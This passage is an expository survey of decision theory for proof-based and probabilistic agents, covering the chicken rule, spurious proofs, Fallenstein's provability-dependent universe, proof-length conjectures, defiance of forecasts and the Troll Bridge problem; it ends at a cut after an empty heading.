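Slepnev noticed that the chicken rule had disappeared from the new formulation and wrote, "I can't remember why we needed it anymore." Fallenstein replied that the 2011 agent searches for only one utility value for each action and guessed that the alternative had not been obvious at the time. Fallenstein had learned from the mathematician Will Sawin that an agent could play chicken implicitly, and recalled that Sawin credited Slepnev with the idea.

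The number of values matters because an agent that keeps the first value it finds may keep a spurious 0 for taking the ten. The 2011 agent needs the explicit rule to prevent this. The best-first agent tries to prove a payoff of 10 before it tries any lower payoff, so a proof that it will not take an action can only make that action look as good as possible. Demski wrote in another comment that if the agent can prove it will not take an action, it can prove arbitrarily good consequences for that action and will want to take it.

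### Spurious proofs that do no harm

Fallenstein pointed out that PA can prove some spurious implications about Slepnev's agent, contrary to what Slepnev's post originally said. Suppose the only outcomes in the five-or-ten problem are 10 and 5, and the agent first considers taking the ten. PA then proves that the agent takes the ten, so it also proves the harmless spurious statement A()=5 → U()=10, as it does for Benson-Tilsen's agent when both lists start with 10.

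Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. A reader was glad that only the "malignant" spurious proofs have to be ruled out. Slepnev changed the post to say that spurious implications can never lead to a suboptimal outcome.

The harmless proof no longer exists if the agent considers taking the five first. The agent then starts by checking whether PA proves A()=5 → U()=10. Since PA also proves A()=5 → U()=5, it would then prove A()≠5, and the agent would take the five. A sound PA therefore has no such proof. The agent moves on to the ten and takes it, as before, but PA can no longer prove that it will do so.

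Adding an unattainable outcome has a similar effect. If the list starts with 20, which neither action yields, the agent cannot get the best outcome on its list. By the argument above, PA then cannot disprove either action, whichever one the agent considers first. The explicit chicken rule guarantees this, but under the best-first search PA can sometimes disprove an action when the agent gets the best outcome on its list.

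### Asking about a different program

The guarantee depends on the agent's reasoning about itself. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares (2015) turns the best-first search into a general evaluator. Given the source code of any universe and any agent, the evaluator is supposed to return the best action available to that agent. An agent that runs the evaluator on its own code and takes the action it returns is the best-first agent.

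Soares tests the evaluator on the program that always outputs Low, with High, Med and Low again worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that High and Med would each lead to 3, so the evaluator names whichever it considers first. It is wrong if it considers Med first, and right only by luck if it considers High first, since the same vacuous argument supports Med.

Soares explains that the best-first agent escapes this because working out what it does requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. This protection fails if the evaluator uses a stronger proof system than the agent. Suppose the agent uses PA, the evaluator uses ZFC, and both consider the five before the ten. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that the agent takes the ten. It therefore proves A()≠5, from which it follows that A()=5 → U()=10. Because the evaluator considers the five first, it finds the proof of this implication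 and names the five as the best action, although the agent correctly takes the ten. The agent cannot make A()≠5 false in response to ZFC's proof, because it responds only to proofs in PA.

Intuitively, the best action available to the always-Low program is High, but Soares was not convinced that the question of its best available action has a meaningful answer without a better account of what an agent is and how it fits into its environment. Fallenstein (2015) gives a concrete example of the difficulty in *Third-person counterfactuals*. In provability logic, a program with a fixed output is just a list of true and false statements. The formula for the universe may contain "true" and "false" in many places, and nothing marks which of them are calls to the program.

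Fallenstein proposes letting the evaluator give no answer for some actions. An action "leads to" an outcome only if PA proves the corresponding if-then statement and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. For the always-Low program, the evaluator therefore gives no answer about what High or Med would have led to. It also gives no answer if PA proves no outcome for an action, because the agent then takes that action in several models of PA, with different outcomes.

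If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, the best-first agent takes the action with the best outcome. But when the agent considers the ten first, PA proves that it will not take the five, so the definition does not determine an outcome for the five. Fallenstein therefore also counts the agent's choice as optimal if some action provably yields the best outcome on the list, in which case the agent gets that outcome.

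## A reward that depends on what is provable: a case where the guarantee is not enough

Fallenstein warns in *Third-person counterfactuals* that this definition can return an answer that seems wrong. Fallenstein's example is a version of the five-or-ten problem with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0:

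```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    if PA proves "A() != 1":
        return 0
    return 10
```

No agent receives the 0, because it would have to take action 1 even though PA proves that it does not, and PA proves nothing false. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets 10. The simplest such agent is a program that just returns 1. PA proves A()=1 from the program's text, so it could prove A()≠1 only if it were inconsistent.

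The best-first agent nevertheless takes action 2 and gets 5, and so does the 2011 agent with its explicit chicken rule. In both cases PA does not prove that the agent will not take action 1, so the rule works as Nesov and Slepnev designed it to.

### Why the agent takes the five

Suppose the best-first agent considers action 1 before action 2. It asks the oracle whether PA proves each of these statements, and acts on the first yes:

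- A()=1 → U()=10. If yes, take action 1.
- A()=2 → U()=10. If yes, take action 2.
- A()=1 → U()=5. If yes, take action 1.
- A()=2 → U()=5. If yes, take action 2.

PA proves the last of these from the text of U, so the search goes no further.

Let C be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not", or A()=1 → □(A()≠1). This looks absurd, but PA proves it by Löb's theorem:

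1. Suppose, within PA, that □C.
2. Then PA proves A()=1 → U()=0, because U returns 0 when the agent takes action 1 and PA proves that it does not.
3. Now suppose also that A()=1. The agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10 or a proof that it yields 5, since the other two questions lead to action 2.
4. PA then proves two different payoffs for action 1. U has only one output, so PA proves A()≠1.
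5. Steps 3 and 4 lead from A()=1 to □(A()≠1), which is what C requires. So PA proves □C → C.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA therefore proves A()=1 → U()=0. It does not prove A()≠1, because the agent would then take action 1, so it proves no payoff other than 0 for that action. Similarly, a proof that action 2 yields 10 would lead to a proof of A()≠2, and the agent would then take action 2. The agent therefore gets the answer "no" three times, then "yes" for action 2, and receives a payoff of 5.

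The explicit rule leads to the same result. The 2011 agent compares payoffs only if PA disproves neither action. Suppose again, within PA, that □C. Then PA proves a payoff of 0 for action 1 and, as before, 5 for action 2. If the rule does not fire, PA proves no other payoff for either action, so the agent compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2. It can take action 1 only if the rule fires on that action, which requires a proof of A()≠1. So PA proves □C → C, and therefore C, whichever action the agent checks first. The agent therefore compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2.

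### Worlds in which the rule fires

PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of PA. *Third-person counterfactuals* therefore treats these models as "impossible possible worlds", which the agent uses to evaluate its actions. PA proves A()=1 → U()=0 exactly when the agent gets 0 in every model in which it takes action 1.

In the model of the ordinary numbers, the agent takes only one action, so anything it can learn about its other actions must come from other models. The chicken rule guarantees that there are models in which it takes those actions, since if the agent took action 1 in no model, PA would prove A()≠1.

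The same program can act differently in different models because the oracle's answers differ. The agent takes action 1 in some models where A()≠1 counts as provable, because the chicken rule fires there, either as an explicit step or through the search order. C implies that the agent takes action 1 only in models of this kind.

The same is true of any universe where PA proves a payoff for every action and one payoff is the highest. In every model where the explicit rule does not fire, the 2011 agent compares these payoffs and takes the best action. It takes any other action only in models where PA counts as having proved that the agent will not take it.

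In Fallenstein's universe, the results for both kinds of agent depend on which action the agent considers first:

| Models of PA in which | Agent that considers action 1 first | Agent that considers action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| PA counts as inconsistent | Takes action 1, gets 0 | Takes action 2, gets 5 |
| PA counts as consistent, but PA+Con(PA) does not | Takes action 2, gets 5 | Takes action 1, gets 0 |
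| PA+Con(PA) counts as consistent (as with the ordinary numbers) | Takes action 2, gets 5 | Takes action 2, gets 5 |

If an agent considers action 1 first, "if I took action 1" therefore means "if arithmetic were inconsistent". If it considers action 2 first, the same phrase means "if arithmetic were consistent but proved its own inconsistency".

This strange reading does no harm in the ordinary five-or-ten problem. Taking the ten yields 10 even in a model where PA counts as inconsistent, because the payoff doesn't depend on proofs. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing also leaves the opaque box empty in every model. But in Fallenstein's universe the payoff depends on what is provable, and that has to be abnormal in any model where the agent takes action 1.

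The rule still gives every action a consistent theory of its consequences, as Nesov had observed. But it does not ensure that the world this theory describes resembles the actual one in respects other than the action. For example, if the agent considers action 1 first, PA with the extra axiom A()=1 is consistent, but one of its theorems is that PA is inconsistent.

### Evil problems and stronger proof systems

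Fallenstein considers the defence that every agent fails somewhere. A LessWrong contributor had argued that one can construct an "evil" problem for any decision theory, and Fallenstein had put the argument into provability logic. In the evil problem for a given agent, the reward is 5 for the action that agent would take in this very problem and 10 for any other action. The agent gets 5, while a trivial program that always takes some other action gets 10. The problem is still fair, since the reward depends only on the action taken.

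Fallenstein had a weaker guarantee for fair problems. If PA can prove that the payoff depends only on the action, then the best-first agent does as well as possible once its proof system contains enough true axioms beyond those of PA. An evil problem aimed at the agent that uses PA does not defeat an agent that uses a stronger system, because the stronger agent is a different program, though it has an evil problem of its own. So PA was already known to be too weak in some cases, and one more failure of an agent that uses PA might seem unimportant.

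The guarantee does not cover Fallenstein's universe. All agents that take action 1 in fact get 10, but PA cannot prove this. In the models in the middle row of the table, an agent that starts by considering action 2 takes action 1 and gets 0, while a program that always returns 1 gets 10.

A stronger system may still help. Suppose an agent searches for proofs in PA+Con(PA), while U still asks about proofs in PA, and the agent considers action 1 first:

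1. If PA proved A()≠1, so would PA+Con(PA), and the agent would take action 1 after its first question.
2. PA could check this, so it would also prove A()=1 and would be inconsistent.
3. The consistency of PA is an axiom of the stronger system, which therefore proves that PA has no proof of A()≠1.
4. The stronger system thus proves A()=1 → U()=10. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

If the agent considers action 2 first, the extra axiom does not help. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, so is the stronger system, and the agent then takes action 2. Now suppose that PA+Con(PA) proves A()≠1. Then PA proves that the agent avoids action 1 if PA is consistent, and it already proves the same if PA is inconsistent. PA therefore proves A()≠1 without the extra axiom, so the argument by Löb's theorem works as before, and the agent takes the five.

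Even where a stronger system helps, the problem returns if U depends on what is provable in that system instead. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports a related failure for an agent that uses a stronger system in each successive search. In a universe with predictors that reason by proof, this agent does worse than a program that always takes the same action.

### A failure without a warning

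Fallenstein's main reply to the defence is that although another program would have earned more in an evil problem, the same agent would not have earned more by acting differently. The problem compares the agent's action with that same agent's action, so if the agent had acted differently, the two would still have matched and the payoff would still have been 5. The definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* gives the same answer.

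The definition can also indicate that it has no answer. Suppose a universe has a good and a bad outcome, and it gives the good one for action 1 if PA is consistent and for action 2 if PA is inconsistent. Let the best-first agent consider action 1 first. PA proves neither outcome for action 1:

- A proof of the good outcome is impossible, because in a model where PA counts as inconsistent, the agent takes action 1 and gets the bad outcome.
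- If PA proved the bad outcome, the agent would find that proof before any proof of the bad outcome for action 2. It would take action 1 and get the good outcome, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

PA proves that action 2 leads to the bad outcome here, because the agent takes action 2 only if PA is consistent. The agent acts on that proof. Fallenstein expected instead that the agent would find no proof for either action and would fall back on a default. Either way, the definition assigns no outcome to action 1. Anyone who applies the definition learns that PA proves too little about the alternatives, and has no reason to expect the agent to choose well.

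The universe with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 has no such indication. By the definition, action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 5, since PA proves these payoffs and refutes neither action. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls such a case "fully informative". The theorem that the best-first agent then chooses optimally is correct, but "optimally" means according to the payoffs that PA proves. The agent's choice and the standard for judging it are therefore both based on the same mistaken payoff for action 1.

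This objection to the rule is more serious than a missed payoff in an artificial problem. Neither action is refutable and each has exactly one provable payoff, but no agent could ever receive the provable payoff for action 1.

### Short proofs as a test of genuine consequences

Perhaps one could tell a genuine consequence from a misleading one by looking at the proofs. Soares and Fallenstein call if-sentences with logically impossible premises "counterpossibles", which include those about actions that a deterministic agent does not take. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Garrabrant conjectured that when "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q", Q really would be true if P were.

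The conjecture gives the intended answer in simple cases such as the five-or-ten problem, where the intended proofs are usually much shorter than the spurious ones. Garrabrant did not define "much shorter" or the idea of a genuine consequence, since defining the latter would already have solved much of the problem. Most participants thought the conjecture had to be false, and they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture" after repeatedly failing to find a counterexample.

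Sam Eisenstat then found one. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives it in this form:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

This agent is a shortened best-first agent. Action 2 obviously yields 5, so if the agent cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, it has no reason to search further.

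PA proves that action 1 pays 0. A slightly simplified version of the proof is:

1. Suppose, within PA, that A()=1.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
3. PA can check that the search succeeds, so it also proves A()=1.
4. PA therefore proves U()=10. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, so U returns 0.

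PA does not prove that taking action 1 yields 10, because PA has a model in which PA is inconsistent. In that model, the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture implies that if the agent took action 1, PA would be inconsistent and the agent would get 0. Intuitively, PA would still be consistent and the agent would get 10. Even someone unsure about this probably wouldn't want a theory that is certain of the opposite.

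Fallenstein's universe is closely related. If the best-first agent considers action 1 first, PA proves A()≠1 exactly when PA is inconsistent, so the two conditions are interchangeable in the text of U. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions a second counterexample from Fallenstein.

The conjecture compares the lengths of two proofs, one of which does not exist here unless the agent's search is limited to proofs of at most n symbols. With that limit, PA can prove both that action 1 gives a reward of 0 and that it gives a reward of 10, since the agent's run shows that it takes action 2. The length of the proof for 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof for 10 has more than n symbols, because the agent would act on a shorter one.

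### From the action back to its cause

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* locates the mistake in step 2 of the proof. The agent takes action 1 because its search succeeds, but the proof goes in the other direction, from the action to the success of the search. This inference is valid, and someone who sees the agent take action 1 may well conclude that the search succeeded. But asking what would happen if the agent took action 1 is different from asking what the action would be evidence of.

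Causal models deal with this by cutting links. In a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, an intervention on a variable cuts the arrows that lead into it. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "storm", for example, the model cuts the arrow from the weather to the needle, so the needle's position no longer gives evidence about the weather. For the agent, the same operation would cut the link between the proof search and the action. U would then return 10, since the action would imply nothing about the consistency of PA. The counterexample shows that logic has no good equivalent of this operation yet.

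An equivalent would need an order among mathematical facts that shows which ones come before the agent's action. In a later discussion, Eisenstat pointed out that one can put the action first and treat everything that provably follows from it as an effect. Proof-based agents already reason this way, and it fails here because the inconsistency of PA then counts as an effect of the action. An objective order among all mathematical statements seemed absurd to Eisenstat, who doubted that there was any fact about whether 417×596=248,532 comes before or after 251×622=156,122.

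Eisenstat also considered a more favourable reading of the proof, on which the truth of an if-sentence about an impossible action depends on what someone knows. People who are confident that PA is consistent expect action 1 to pay 10 regardless of what the agent does. An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it might regard the matter as depending on its own choice. But if the agent simply doesn't know, it should have no answer about action 1, whereas PA proves a definite and apparently wrong one.

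The same pattern recurs in *Troll Bridge*, a later puzzle with a similar proof by Löb's theorem.

### Reasoning from premises that contradict each other

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the proof-length idea by adding what we believe about PA to the premises. In Eisenstat's example, the assumptions are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These contradict each other, given the agent's program, so every statement follows from them, but some statements have much shorter proofs than others. The proposal gives each statement a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the statement has a much shorter proof than its negation.

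With these premises, U()=10 has a very short proof, which only requires looking up what U returns when the agent takes action 1 and PA is consistent. Proving U()=0 requires deriving the contradiction through the incompleteness theorem. The value of U()=10 is therefore close to 1, as intuition requires, and the same reasoning gives the intended answer in Fallenstein's universe.

The method suits premises whose contradictions are hard to find. Mathematicians can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false, provided that every proof of the theorem is long, but they can say very little about a premise that leads to a contradiction within a few lines. For a premise of that second kind, the proposal assigns no values close to 0 or 1. The method is also meant only for judging an agent from outside, and the post makes no claim about how an agent would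 behave if it used the method to choose its own actions.

Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later revisited proof length using a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It had to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation in order to give definite answers about impossible worlds.

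## Forecasts made by others: defiant machines and a weak predictor

The agents described so far defy proofs in a system that they consult themselves. An agent can also defy a forecast that someone else makes. The simplest form of the trick is Alan Turing's argument about the halting problem. Suppose someone offers a program `halts` that supposedly decides whether any given program eventually halts. We can then write a program D that asks about itself:

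```
def D():
    if halts(D):
        loop forever
    return 0
```

If `halts` returns yes, D runs forever, and if it returns no, D stops, so either answer is false. Nesov points out that an agent can use the same step against forecasters that cover only some programs, as long as it can simulate them in enough detail.

Defiance can have different effects on a forecast:

- The forecast may be wrong. This happens if `halts` gives an answer about D.
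- There may be no forecast. If `halts` never makes a mistake, it cannot give an answer about D.
- There may be a correct forecast that the program never sees. If `halts` runs forever on D, then D never gets past its first line, so it does not halt. Anyone who studies the two programs can know this, because D consults only `halts`.

### Machines that defy forecasts

Since the 1960s, philosophers have debated what such cases imply about determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that is given a prediction of whether it will flash red or green, and then flashes the other color. Such a box is easy to build, even in a deterministic world, yet it seems that someone who knew that world's laws and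 past well enough could predict anything in it, including what the box will do.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that defiance can defeat even a forecaster who keeps the forecast secret. His argument concerns a chooser who wants above all to prove the forecaster wrong, knows everything the forecaster knows, and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that the chooser will take option a, the chooser would work this out and take another option, so the information would imply a falsehood. True information cannot do this, so it implies no forecast of the choice, not even one that the forecaster could keep secret.

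One objection is that people may not be free to do the opposite of a correct forecast. Scriven answered with an experiment. A forecaster announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing forecaster would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024.

In 1966, Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven's argument assumes the forecaster and the chooser both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. That may be impossible, because each has to work through the other's calculation. Suppose, for simplicity, that each can finish only by doing more steps than the other. A chooser with a million steps then escapes a forecaster with half a million, but a forecaster with two million will predict that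 chooser correctly. So for every forecaster there is a chooser who escapes, but it doesn't follow that a single chooser escapes every forecaster, which is what Scriven wanted to show. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't rescue the argument, because an unlimited forecaster could keep up, and neither would ever stop.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) avoids this race by making the forecaster reveal its answer at a fixed time before the action. Let the forecast P and the action A each be 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires P=A, but the device sets A=not-P, and no amount of computing power can satisfy both equations. An observer outside the universe can still predict the action, because the device cannot react to that observer's forecast. If the forecaster prints 0 whenever it finds no solution, the observer can work out that it will print 0 and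 that the device will then choose 1. The forecaster may be able to compute this too, but if it printed 1, the device would choose 0.

In Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), Fred Schmidlap reads in a book about his life that he will put on green socks on Tuesday, and he puts on pink ones out of spite. If the book also predicts his spite, Fred can read that too and put on the green socks. The book could be correct if its author kept it secret, or if Fred did not mind being predictable.

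In a story reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), Alvin Goldman (1968) imagined a correct book whose reader tries to refute it. The narrator finds a book of his life and reads that in 18 minutes he will be reading a certain sentence. He closes the book to prevent this, but later misremembers the time of the entry. Believing that he has already refuted the book, he opens it to check and reads the sentence at the predicted moment. Goldman's point was that a deterministic world could contain correct predictions of people's actions and still look much like ours. Rummens and Cuypers agree that such a book is possible, but consider it a quirky exception that depends on coincidences determinism does not guarantee.

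Scriven concluded that determinism does not imply predictability, even in principle, although every action may still be explainable afterwards. Rummens and Cuypers reply that determinism does imply predictability for an observer outside the universe, but not for a forecaster inside it. They also argue that unpredictability is not evidence of free will, since a simple machine can defy forecasts.

Philosophers still disagree about why a forecaster inside a deterministic world cannot match the outside observer. Ismael argues that the future follows only from the total state of the world, and a forecaster inside the world could collect facts forever without knowing that it had all the relevant ones. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, finds this inadequate and defends an earlier explanation of Ismael's. On that view, the laws of nature are patterns in everything that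 ever happens, including what the defiant device will do, so a forecaster with such a device in its future cannot yet know the laws. Dorst concedes that there may be nothing to explain, because it is logically impossible for a working device to receive a correct forecast and defy it. Turing's argument likewise shows that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt, and computability theorists did not look for a further explanation.

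### Defiance that never happens

Under the chicken rule, the forecaster is the agent's own proof system S. Ismael's box defies every forecast it receives, but the agent never has to defy a sound S. Scriven's chooser wants to surprise the forecaster, whereas the rule guards only against spurious payoffs, so it does not matter whether anyone else can predict the agent.

The argument for the rule is nevertheless close to Scriven's, but it uses the axioms of S where his uses the forecaster's information. Rummens and Cuypers object that Scriven confuses what the information implies with what someone inside the world can deduce from it. In a deterministic world, complete information implies the action, even if no forecaster can announce it correctly.

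This objection does not apply to the oracle agent, which can react to anything S implies about its actions, however long the proof. A system stronger than S is like the observer outside the universe, because it can predict the agent without the agent reacting to its forecasts.

An agent without an oracle is more like the chooser in Lewis and Richardson's reply, because S proves what the agent will do and the agent only has to decide before finding the proof.

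### A strong agent and a weak predictor

In Newcomb's problem, it pays to be predictable, because the opaque box holds the million only if the predictor expects one-boxing. In 2011 Slepnev described a version, now known as "Agent Simulates Predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and see what it predicts. The agent's payoffs are the usual ones:

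| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor expects one-boxing** | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| **Predictor expects two-boxing** | 0 | 1,000 |

Once the agent knows the prediction, two-boxing pays 1,000 more than one-boxing, whichever prediction was made. A predictor that can work this out predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only 1,000. A weaker agent that could not run the predictor might have received a million.

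*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* derives this result for the best-first agent. The predictor has an oracle for proofs in ZFC. The agent has a second-level oracle, which also answers questions about programs that call ordinary oracles, so it can find out what the predictor does. The predictor can prove that the agent will two-box whatever the prediction, so it leaves the box empty. Without the second-level oracle, the best-first agent proves that one-boxing pays a million and one-boxes.

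The chicken rule does not prevent this failure. The best-first agent misses the best outcome on its list, so its proof system, if sound, cannot have proved that the agent won't take one of the two actions. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that the agent's proof system does not establish that the predictor's system is consistent, which might justify two-boxing, but still found it worrying that the agent proves a payoff of 0 for one-boxing rather than 1,000,000. As in Fallenstein's universe, the agent has one definite payoff for each action, and comparing them leads it to the smaller reward.

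### Making the prediction unprovable

Nesov's 2012 proposal applies the chicken rule's trick to the predictor's decision. The agent proves the same prediction whether it considers one-boxing or two-boxing, so it cannot see that its choice makes a difference to the opaque box. Nesov wanted to prevent the agent from proving the prediction outright, while still letting it prove what the prediction would be given each choice. The proposal specifies both programs:

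- The predictor uses its limited computing power to look for a proof that the agent one-boxes. If it finds one, it fills the opaque box. Otherwise it expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
- The agent searches for proofs for up to M steps. If it proves that the predictor expects one-boxing, it takes both boxes.

The agent's clause may look self-defeating, because it calls for two-boxing just when the predictor has filled the box. But if both programs use sound proof systems, the agent never acts on it:

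1. Suppose that within M steps the agent proves that the predictor expects one-boxing.
2. The agent's proof system is sound, so the predictor does expect one-boxing.
3. The predictor must then have proved that the agent one-boxes, and its proof system is sound too, so the agent one-boxes.
4. But the clause makes the agent two-box. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not find such a proof within M steps.

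The prediction can still be provable given the agent's choice. To one-box for the intended reason, the agent needs to prove that the predictor expects one-boxing if the agent one-boxes, and two-boxing if it two-boxes. It can then derive payoffs of 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, as in the original problem. Cooperation between copies in the prisoner's dilemma relies on the same combination.

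The harder statement to prove is that the predictor will expect one-boxing if the agent one-boxes. For this to hold, the weak predictor must be able to prove that the agent will one-box, and the agent must establish this before it has done enough computation to find the prediction directly.

### Objections to the proposal

Slepnev asked whether the agent's clause would simply lead the predictor to predict two-boxing. Nesov answered that the predictor might not be able to predict one-boxing unconditionally, and that its decision to fill the box might mean only that the agent one-boxes if the predictor expects one-boxing. This answer leaves a gap, because step 3 above requires the predictor to have proved outright that the agent one-boxes.

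Wei Dai found the answer unclear and made the objection more precise. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the record of its run is a proof that it made this forecast, and the proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks all proofs up to that length must find it. The clause could therefore prevent the agent from finding the proof only by preventing the predictor from forecasting one-boxing.

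Nesov replied that the agent would not search that far. It would decide early, after finding a short proof that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent one-boxes. M would be very small compared with the number of steps the agent could carry out.

Suppose M is 1,000, the predictor has a million steps, and the agent could carry out a billion. If the agent finds the proofs it needs within 1,000 steps, it one-boxes and stops. The predictor may then be able to follow the agent's whole run and prove that it one-boxes. The agent could have simulated the predictor in about a million steps, but it has already chosen by then, so in Lewis and Richardson's terms it lets the forecaster win the race.

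This reply answers Dai's point about long proofs but does not show that the agent will find the short ones. If the agent does not find them, it may keep searching and simulate the predictor after all. The predictor therefore has to prove that the agent will stop early before it can predict one-boxing, but whether the agent stops early depends on what the agent can prove about the predictor. Nesov did not resolve this circularity. The first open problem at the end of the post is to formalise the analysis and prove that the agent one-boxes and that the predictor expects it to.

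Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose decisions it should make unpredictable, and thought this might be a fatal problem. Nesov replied that the post did not offer a complete decision algorithm, and suggested that the agent might try to make all sorts of facts unprovable outright, as long as they remained provable given its choice. Nesov thought this combination might even define what it means to gain control over an event.

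It is not clear how an agent could do this without already knowing which facts depend on its choice. The clause works against the predictor because two-boxing would make a prediction of one-boxing false. A similar clause about rain would not stop the agent from proving that it will rain tomorrow, because two-boxing would not make that false. If the agent found such a proof, it would two-box for no good reason.

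## An agent with probabilities: actions judged impossible

All the agents so far act on what they can prove. An agent can instead assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own action, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes it. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory (EDT). It replaces the material conditional with a conditional probability, but this also fails when the agent is sure that it won't take the action, because the conditional probability is then undefined.

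### Dividing by zero

The usual formula for conditional probability is a ratio:

P(U=u | A=a) = P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a)

Suppose an agent in the five-or-ten problem assigns probability 0.2 to taking the ten. It knows that the ten pays 10, so "I take the ten and get 10" also has probability 0.2. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the expected payoff of taking the ten is 10. But if the agent is certain that it will take the five, both probabilities are 0, and the ratio 0/0 is undefined. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek states the formula with the explicit condition that the divisor is greater than 0.

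Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is hard to avoid for an agent that knows its own source code. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so the agent is certain of its action and gives every alternative a probability of 0.

For an agent with probabilities, the natural counterpart of the chicken rule is "if P(A=a)=0, take a". Demski defended the chicken rule in a comment on Slepnev's 2014 post, after Slepnev had wondered why anyone needed it. Demski argued that an agent that can prove which action it will take may have to divide by zero to evaluate the others. The rule prevents such proofs, so the conditional probabilities stay well defined.

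According to *Troll Bridge*, the two rules are the same when the agent gives probability 0 to every statement its logic refutes and a positive probability to every other statement. An action then has probability 0 exactly when the agent's logic proves that the agent will not take it. If the logic is sound, it never proves this.

One could also treat conditional probability as the basic notion instead of defining it by the ratio, as some philosophers do, according to Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities*. It can then have a value even when the ratio does not. The agent would still need a reason to expect 10 rather than 0 from an action it is certain not to take. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers basing the estimates on bets that are refunded if the agent does not take the action, but expects this approach to need the chicken rule too, since every bet on an impossible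 action would be refunded. An agent that evaluates actions by counterfactuals not derived from conditional probabilities could do without the rule.

### A probability that is only infinitesimal

Benson-Tilsen warns that the probability-zero rule may not work as intended for an agent with a probability distribution over complete logical theories, each of which settles every question the agent can express. Such an agent needs to reason about its own probabilities, and Paul Christiano and three co-authors developed a framework for this. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the framework as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which says that a formal language of this kind cannot define its own truth.

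In the framework, the agent knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly. If its probability for a statement is strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it is. Suppose the agent knows that it would take action a only because of the rule. For this agent, "I take a" is equivalent to "my probability of taking a is 0".

1. Suppose the probability of taking a were positive, say 0.3. The agent would be certain that it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain that the rule did not apply. It would then give taking a a probability of 0, not 0.3.
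2. The probability must therefore be 0. So the agent also gives a probability of 0 to the equivalent statement, "my probability of taking a is 0". It is certain that the probability is greater than 0.
3. It is also certain that the probability is less than 0.1, less than 0.01 and less than any other positive fraction.

An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive fraction. The agent is certain that its probability of taking a is infinitesimal, but it would still have to divide by 0. Hájek counts both zero and infinitesimal probabilities among the "trouble spots" of the ratio formula.

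### A bridge the agent will not cross

Even when every conditional probability is defined, the rule can lead to a bad choice. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Eisenstat, describes an agent deciding whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying behind is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses only because of the chicken rule. The agent uses the first of these clauses that applies:

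1. If P(cross)=0, cross.
2. If P(not cross)=0, do not cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff. In a tie, do not cross.

The agent is certain of everything its logic proves. That logic can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It cannot have done so under clause 3, because it would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
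3. It must have crossed under clause 1, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and stays put. An agent that cannot prove its own logic consistent may reasonably assign a small probability to clause 1. If it thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross for that reason, its expected payoff from crossing would be 0.99×10 − 0.01×10 = 9.8. Instead, it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, and it would refuse to cross even if the payoff from the explosion were only −0.000001.

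As in Fallenstein's universe, the agent has a definite estimate for the action it rejects, but that estimate describes what happens when the chicken rule makes the agent take the action.

### From zero to a threshold

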